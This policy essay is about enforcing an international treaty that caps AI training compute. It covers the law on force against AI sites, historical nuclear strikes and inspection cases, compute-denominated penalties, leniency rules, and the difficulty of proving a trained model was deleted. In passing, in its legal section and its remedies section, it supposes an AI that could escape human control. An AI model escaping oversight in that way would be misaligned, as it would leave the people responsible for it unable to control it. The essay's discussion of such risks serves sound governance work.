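Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the two leading powers can't credibly threaten to attack each other's AI sites, because neither could hit hundreds of them without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. He thinks a policy of attacking on ambiguous evidence would leave both sides permanently close to war.

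Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse, conceal and harden their data centres so that neither could gain much by breaking the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient.

This advice conflicts with a compute agreement, which needs chips to be where inspectors can find them. It also conflicts with MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, states could threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. A promise not to attack declared sites would fit a compute agreement better than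 dispersal, because it would reward a state for putting its chips where inspectors can count them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates the danger of war, and that their proposals reduce that danger. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM where states are already racing. Under a working compute agreement, however, states would not be racing, and a standing threat to attack on suspicion would itself add a danger.

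### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must report to the Council immediately, and its response must be necessary and proportionate.

Training a model is not an armed attack, so the legal argument is about how early a state may act:

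| View of self-defence | When a state may use force | Would a secret training run qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Once an armed attack has begun | No |
| Anticipatory | When an attack is imminent and nothing else can stop it | Only if an attack using the model was imminent |
| Preventive | Against a grave threat that may develop later | Possibly, but few governments accept this view |

The anticipatory view goes back to 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no moment for deliberation. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack, but said it must take more distant threats to the Security Council. The United States had claimed a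 wider right in its 2002 national security strategy, the year before it invaded Iraq.

The MIRI draft invokes Article 51 and says that self-defence may require action before superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. That may happen, but the claim has little support in present law. Article 51 is even harder to apply to an AI that might escape human control, since no state would be planning an attack.

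A treaty cannot simply permit what the UN Charter forbids, because the Charter prevails over other agreements. Parties could argue that they had consented in advance to attacks on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty offers a partial precedent, since it lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the union's assembly of members has to decide on an intervention, whereas the MIRI draft leaves the decision to one state. The consent argument also would not cover attacks on non-parties, since they would not have agreed to the treaty. A state cannot justify an attack as a countermeasure either, because countermeasures may not involve force.

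The law on cyber sabotage is less settled. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its effects, so one that destroyed equipment would probably count as force, while one that only interrupted a training run might not. Such an interruption could be a lawful countermeasure if the breach was real. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war if their systems supported the fighting.

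### Iraq's reactor in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* recounts that Israel called the attack defensive and said Iraq meant to use the reactor for weapons. Israel had already sabotaged equipment for the reactor in France in 1979, and Iran had bombed the site in 1980 with little effect.

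Using Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor forced the country onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Jeffrey Fields, writing for USC Dornsife, quotes her study's description of Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized". A decade after the attack, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Supporters of preventive attacks often cite Osirak as a success because Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991.

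Dan Reiter, a political scientist, doubts that the attack caused any substantial delay. He argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, among other things, that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Arms Control Wonk (2005) followed up his sources and found that the Iraqi scientists all said the reactor was not part of a secret weapons programme, because international inspectors would have detected its misuse, and that the secret enrichment effort began in the days after the attack. Most of these accounts appeared after the 2003 invasion, when the scientists may have wanted to make Iraq's earlier intentions look innocent. Nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor.

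Reiter's wider review concluded that preventive attacks "generally fail", according to Duck of Minerva. Syria may be an exception, because it is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. American officials said Syria had relied on North Korean help, which would have made the reactor hard to replace.

The effects of an attack on a data centre would also last longer if the owner could not replace what it lost. A country that imports all its chips might never rebuild if suppliers cut it off, but one that makes or smuggles chips could start again in small hidden clusters, much as Iraq moved from a reactor under inspection to secret enrichment.

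### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Early estimates of the setback to Iran's programme differed widely:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| President Trump, 22 June | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| Preliminary US military intelligence assessment, leaked on 24 June | Delay of a few months |
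| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, 28 June | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman, 2 July | Delay of up to two years |

Inspectors could not settle the question because they lost access to the bombed sites. Radio Farda (2025) reported that Iran soon adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, though inspectors later visited some undamaged facilities.

At the time of the attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The agency doesn't know how much of it is left or where it is. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit, and the agency has never seen the plant. It still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). *IAEA unable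 to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex. Libnanews also points out that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

War broke out again on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The nuclear sites were attacked again. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

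In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* says inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested the request was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked.

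Inspectors had seen no rebuilding after 16 months, so the attacks achieved more than the most pessimistic early estimates implied. But the second round of bombing makes it impossible to say how long the first would have kept the sites out of use. The attacks also left a previously known stock of uranium unaccounted for, and within nine months the attackers were fighting a much larger war. A conflict that kills the target's head of state is hard to reconcile with a rule like the MIRI draft's ban on regime change.

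An attack on declared data centres could end inspections in the same way. The other parties would then have to search for any surviving chips and for copies of a model small enough to fit on a portable drive. Under the MIRI draft, a state attacked by the United States or China would have a further reason to keep inspectors out, because the technical body would have to tell the attacker what the attack had missed.

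### Where force is plausible

Even a government that is certain of a breach has to compare what an attack would prevent with what it might provoke. Let L be the harm from letting the breach continue, q the chance that an attack would stop it, and E the expected harm from the attack and any retaliation. Attacking does less harm than waiting only when

q × L > E

Suppose L is 100 points and q is 50 per cent, so the left side is 50. If the attack and the target's retaliation would do 20 points of harm in total, attacking does less harm than waiting. But if the target has nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would do 10,000 points of harm, a 0.5 per cent chance of one is enough to cancel the whole benefit.

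The result is very different for anyone who thinks the breach itself could cause a catastrophe on that scale. If L were also 10,000, the attacker could accept almost a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might reason this way if they thought a rival's AI threatened their sovereignty. But Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect danger, so for many breaches L would be far too small to justify such a risk.

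How plausible force is therefore depends mainly on who the suspected party is:

| Suspected party | Could others plausibly use force? |
|---|---|
| Company whose own government cooperates | No need, because the police can seize the chips |
| State with a few large sites, imported chips and no nuclear protector | Yes, especially if the United States and China agree |
| State under a nuclear power's protection | Only if the protector stands aside |
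| Smaller nuclear power, such as North Korea | Covert sabotage perhaps, open attack very unlikely |
| United States or China | Covert sabotage perhaps, open attack hardly at all |

Force is most plausible against the second group, and it might also be lawful. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a third country's project, the Security Council could authorise an attack unless Britain, France or Russia vetoed it.

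Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites. The United States considered attacking North Korea's reactor in 1994 but decided against it, partly because North Korea could have devastated Seoul with conventional weapons. No government has openly attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since its first nuclear test in 2006.

China and the United States are the hardest cases. Both have nuclear weapons, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, and both have many data centres and the industry to replace lost equipment. An open attack on either would therefore be more dangerous than one on a smaller state and less likely to stop the work for long. Covert sabotage might delay the work, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that hostile activity using AI, even short of open conflict, could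 turn a minor crisis into a major war.

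## Restoring compliance and closing a case

A state under penalties may return to compliance because the pressure worked, because a new government took over, or because it already has what it wanted. The other parties then have to decide what it must do before they lift the penalties. Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament is irreversible only if others have verified it and something prevents the state from starting again. Inspectors can meet both conditions for chips by counting them and taking them away, but they can meet neither for a trained model, because it is a file that anyone can copy.

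### What a violator must do

| Demand | How inspectors can check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the forbidden training | Power meters, unplugged cables, staff on site | A second cluster elsewhere |
| Declare every chip, training run and saved model | Sales records, power bills, job logs, interviews | Smuggled chips, copies of the model |
| Give up hardware | Serial numbers, supervised destruction | Chips missing from the declaration |
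| Accept closer monitoring | Resident inspectors, reruns of sample jobs | Work at exempt military sites |

The violator should stop the violation at once but destroy nothing until inspectors have seen it, because the chips and logs are evidence. Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction, and parties may not destroy chips unsupervised. A state therefore can't account for 5,000 missing chips by saying that it scrapped them last year.

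Inspectors can confirm that a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists, but to find out whether it is complete, they have to reconstruct past activity. At a site where 10,000 chips have run for 100 days, they can rule out a second run of 10^24 FLOP only if less than 3 per cent of the chip-hours are unexplained. A treaty could adopt this as the standard for closing a case, so that the violator would know what it had to prove.

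How much hardware a violator gives up could depend on how much time the other parties want for a response. A violator that keeps 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s would need 29 days instead of three to repeat a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Its researchers would still know how to do it. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing such researchers and tracking where they work. They also point to a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

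The MIRI draft states when an attack on a violator must end, but not when sanctions or extra monitoring must end. Because its council decides by consensus, the accuser could probably keep a penalty in place indefinitely. If penalties lapsed unless both powers voted to keep them, a guilty power could end its own penalty by voting against it. Having an independent panel decide when penalties end would avoid both problems.

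Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, a state that exceeds its emissions target has three months to submit a plan that explains the causes, the remedy and the timetable. The enforcement branch must then restore the state's right to sell emission permits, unless it decides that the state has not shown it will meet its next target. The branch suspended Greece's trading rights in April 2008 and restored them that November.

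Lifting penalties in stages would give the violator a reason to complete each step. For example, it might regain access to rented chips after a verified halt, but be allowed to buy new ones only after inspectors had checked the whole declaration.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Inspectors can watch an engineer destroy a drive, but they can't know whether someone copied it beforehand. Even an honest government can miss copies. In 2007 the Swiss government destroyed files, including nuclear weapon designs, that had been seized from suspected members of the smuggling network that had supplied Libya. In 2009 it announced that copies of some of the files had turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive.

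A trained model needs only electricity and a few chips to run, whereas a bomb design is of limited use without uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can control. The agreement also makes a hidden model more valuable. Without an agreement, rivals would probably overtake the model within a year or two, but if everyone else stops training larger models, it could stay ahead for as long as they comply.

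Four partial remedies are available:

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on the chips needed to run the model | Fewer copies at work | One copy fits on chips a state may lawfully keep |
| Custody by a third party | Others can test the model and watch its declared use | A secret second copy |
| Disclosure to the other parties | No one-sided advantage | A dangerous model in more hands |
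| Matching training allowance | Others can catch up | More dangerous models, and a reward for breaking the limit |

The MIRI draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a violator could run one copy of a terabyte-sized model without breaking the rule on chips. Running a thousand copies would take about 16,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. Chip controls would therefore help a lot if the danger came from thousands of copies doing research together, but hardly at all if one copy could design a weapon.

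The violator could also run the model in a declared data centre alongside lawful models. Scher and Thiergart propose slow connections between groups of chips, which would let a model answer questions but make large-scale training impractical. These connections would not show inspectors which model was answering. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what running models do.

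Under custody, a neutral body would keep the declared copy of the model in a data centre that both sides trust, and the violator would use it from outside. If the outgoing connection carried only one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to leak out. The other parties could meanwhile test what the model can do and prepare for it.

The violator might hand over a weaker version of the model, so inspectors would need to confirm that they had the right file. They could start from a version saved partway through the training run, repeat a short stretch of training on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved version. Custody can't rule out a secret copy, but a state that is allowed to use the model openly has less reason to keep one. Allowing open use also lets the violator keep part of what it gained by cheating.

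If the other parties mainly fear falling behind, they could demand copies of the model. Each would then have what the violator has, and they would not need proof that the violator had deleted it. But if they fear that the model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, giving it to more states increases the danger.

A matching allowance, under which the other states may train with as much compute as the violator used, has the same drawback. It also lets a state that dislikes the limit raise it for everyone by breaking it and then settling. Custody and chip controls are better where the model is the threat, although neither would stop a government from using a hidden copy.

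### A penalty counted in compute

Under Kyoto's rules, a state that emitted more than its allowance in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next. A compute agreement could use the same formula:

deduction = 1.3 × (compute used − compute allowed)

The MIRI draft limits individual training runs but sets no yearly total, so drafters would have to add one before any excess could be deducted from it. Suppose each state may use 10^25 FLOP a year for approved training, and one run uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit per run is 10^24. The excess is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Deducting 1.3 times that amount, or 3.9 × 10^24, leaves the state 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the following year, enough for six runs at the limit instead of ten.

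On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s perform 3.9 × 10^24 operations in just over 11 days. Renting them for that long at $2 an hour each would cost about $5.4 million, a small price for a model that no other state is allowed to build.

A state that carries out a forbidden training run can't make up for it by giving up several smaller runs later, because the forbidden model would still exist. It could make up for excess carbon emissions this way, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm no matter who emits it or when. With training compute, the size of each run matters as well as the total. Four runs of 10^24 FLOP produce four permitted models, but one run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP produces a forbidden one.

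The multiplier of 1.3 also assumes that others will almost certainly notice the excess. If m is the multiplier and p the chance that the state has to pay, the state expects to lose at least as much compute as it took only when

m × p ≥ 1

If m is 1.3, the chance that the state gives up the compute it owes must be at least 77 per cent. If that chance were 40 per cent, as in the earlier example of sanctions, m would have to be 2.5 just to recover the original amount of compute on average.

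Very large breaches create the opposite problem. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would lead to a deduction of about 1.29 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly 13 years of the state's allowance. A government facing a deduction that large would probably leave the agreement.

Canada left Kyoto in similar circumstances. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw and said that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first period ended, so the enforcement branch never calculated a deduction.

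Canada could escape the penalty because it lay in the future and applied only to members. Even a state that stayed could have bargained for a larger allowance in the next period to make up for the deduction. A compute agreement could avoid this by imposing the penalty immediately, for example by keeping some of the violator's chips switched off under inspection. It could also require each party to place chips in a third country as a deposit when it joins. The MIRI draft's rule that a departing state gives up its clusters would serve the same purpose if it could be enforced.

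### South Africa's incomplete confession

Nuclear disarmament provides the best evidence on how inspectors close a case. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) draws on his part in three such efforts: voluntary visits in South Africa, confrontational inspections in Iraq and small-scale inspections in Libya.

South Africa had secretly completed six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, reports that dismantling began in July 1990 and that the last of the bomb uranium was back in store by 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material on 30 October 1991 but did not mention the bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk revealed only on 24 March 1993. Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal them earlier, because the treaty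 applies only from the date a state joins.

The agency's members had already asked it to check whether South Africa's inventory was complete. According to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) in the *IAEA Bulletin*, inspectors needed old operating records, access to closed plants and extensive help from South African officials. After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team. In September 1993, 22 months after the first inspectors arrived, it reported finding no sign that anything was missing.

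South Africa made the task harder by destroying evidence. *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, written at the time, records the country's claim that it had destroyed all the bomb components, including drawings and computer software. Inspectors could not confirm that no copies survived, but they could use the enrichment plant's records to estimate how much bomb material the plant had made. Job logs would serve the same purpose at a data centre. A violator that erased its job logs along with its model would destroy the best evidence that it had trained only one model.

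### Libya's quick dismantling and slow verification

Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October, officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Less than six weeks later, in late January 2004, American aircraft removed the most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents.

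The United States also rewarded Libya quickly, lifting most of its trade restrictions in April 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006. By then, the IAEA's board had found Libya in non-compliance but had not asked for penalties.

Kerr (2019), in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States*, counts Libya among the states that completely ended their nuclear weapons programmes. But the IAEA did not return to routine inspections there until September 2008, nearly five years after Libya announced that it would give up its programme, partly because the agency had to trace foreign suppliers. Libya's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared mustard gas shells that he had hidden. A state can therefore cooperate enough to win sanctions relief and still hide something, so a treaty needs a way to reopen a closed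 case.

### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The ban on Iraqi oil exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had complied, so any permanent member could prolong the ban with a veto.

Most of Iraq's disarmament succeeded. Inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. In October 1997 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material.

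Iraq nevertheless made it almost impossible to account fully for its weapons. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of them without inspectors present, and later it could not prove how many. It denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the head of its weapons programmes, defected and it had to admit much more. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt Iraq's statements, even when they were true.

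American policy also gave Iraq little reason to cooperate. In November 1997 President Bill Clinton said that sanctions would last "until the end of time" or as long as Saddam Hussein lasted. On 31 October 1998 he signed a law that made Saddam's removal an aim of American policy, and Iraq ended its cooperation with the UN's weapons inspectors the same day. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days that December. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for using force against a state that obstructs inspectors, but the bombing also kept inspectors out of Iraq for almost four years. Questions the inspectors had not resolved later supported the false accusation of 2002 and 2003.

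Two rules could have helped. The Council could have promised to end the oil ban once inspectors reached a stated level of confidence, and left the remaining gaps in the evidence to long-term monitoring. It could also have kept other complaints about Saddam's government out of the decision. A compute agreement will need similar rules, because some logs will always be missing and the accuser will usually have other disputes with the violator.

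### Whether confession pays

A government accused of a breach can learn little from South Africa's success with openness. South Africa had never broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it returned to favour much more because apartheid ended. Its government clearly thought that openness had helped, and Polity's *Background on the Role and Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* includes the government's claim to have played a leading role in non-proliferation ever since.

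Libya's experience is more relevant and less encouraging. After agreeing to disarm, Gaddafi had seven years of better relations with the West, and then NATO aircraft helped the rebels who killed him. NATO intervened because of his attacks on the uprising, but North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. A violator with a powerful AI model might likewise fear giving up the protection it provides in return for promises that a later government could ignore.

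Iraq's leaders had the least reason to confess fully, because each late admission damaged their credibility and the United States had told them that full compliance would not bring sanctions relief. States have more reason to confess when the reward is specific and prompt, and when no single accuser can withhold it.

### Leniency for governments that report a company

Leniency is most likely to work when a company has broken the limit without its government's approval. Under the MIRI draft, a government must halt and report such a training run but gets nothing in return. The Kyoto Protocol's rules let a state raise a question about its own compliance, and that question skips the usual preliminary check.

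Competition law goes further. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

A simple condition shows when leniency could persuade a government to report. Let P be the penalty if others discover the breach, q the chance that they do, G the government's gain from the finished model, and k the share of the penalty that remains after a confession. Suppose the government loses the model whether it confesses or others catch it. Confessing pays when

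k × P < q × P − (1 − q) × G

Suppose the penalty is 100 points and the chance of discovery is 40 per cent. If the model belongs to a company and is worth only 10 points to the government, the government should confess if doing so cuts the penalty to 34 points or less, a reduction of about two-thirds. If the government wanted the model and values it at 100 points, even a full pardon would not persuade it to confess, because it would also need a reward of at least 20 points.

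Leniency could be more effective when a company rents chips in another country, because its home government and the government hosting the data centre may both know about the run. If only the first to report received leniency, each would have to worry that the other would report first.

A government could secretly back a company's training run, wait for it to finish, keep a copy of the model and then report the company to escape punishment. Leniency should therefore apply only if the government reports the run within a few days of learning about it and before inspectors open a case. The government should also have to hand over the saved versions of the model, the logs and the chips, and let the staff talk freely to inspectors. If training had already finished, the government should receive a smaller reduction in punishment, because nobody could prove that it had not kept a copy.
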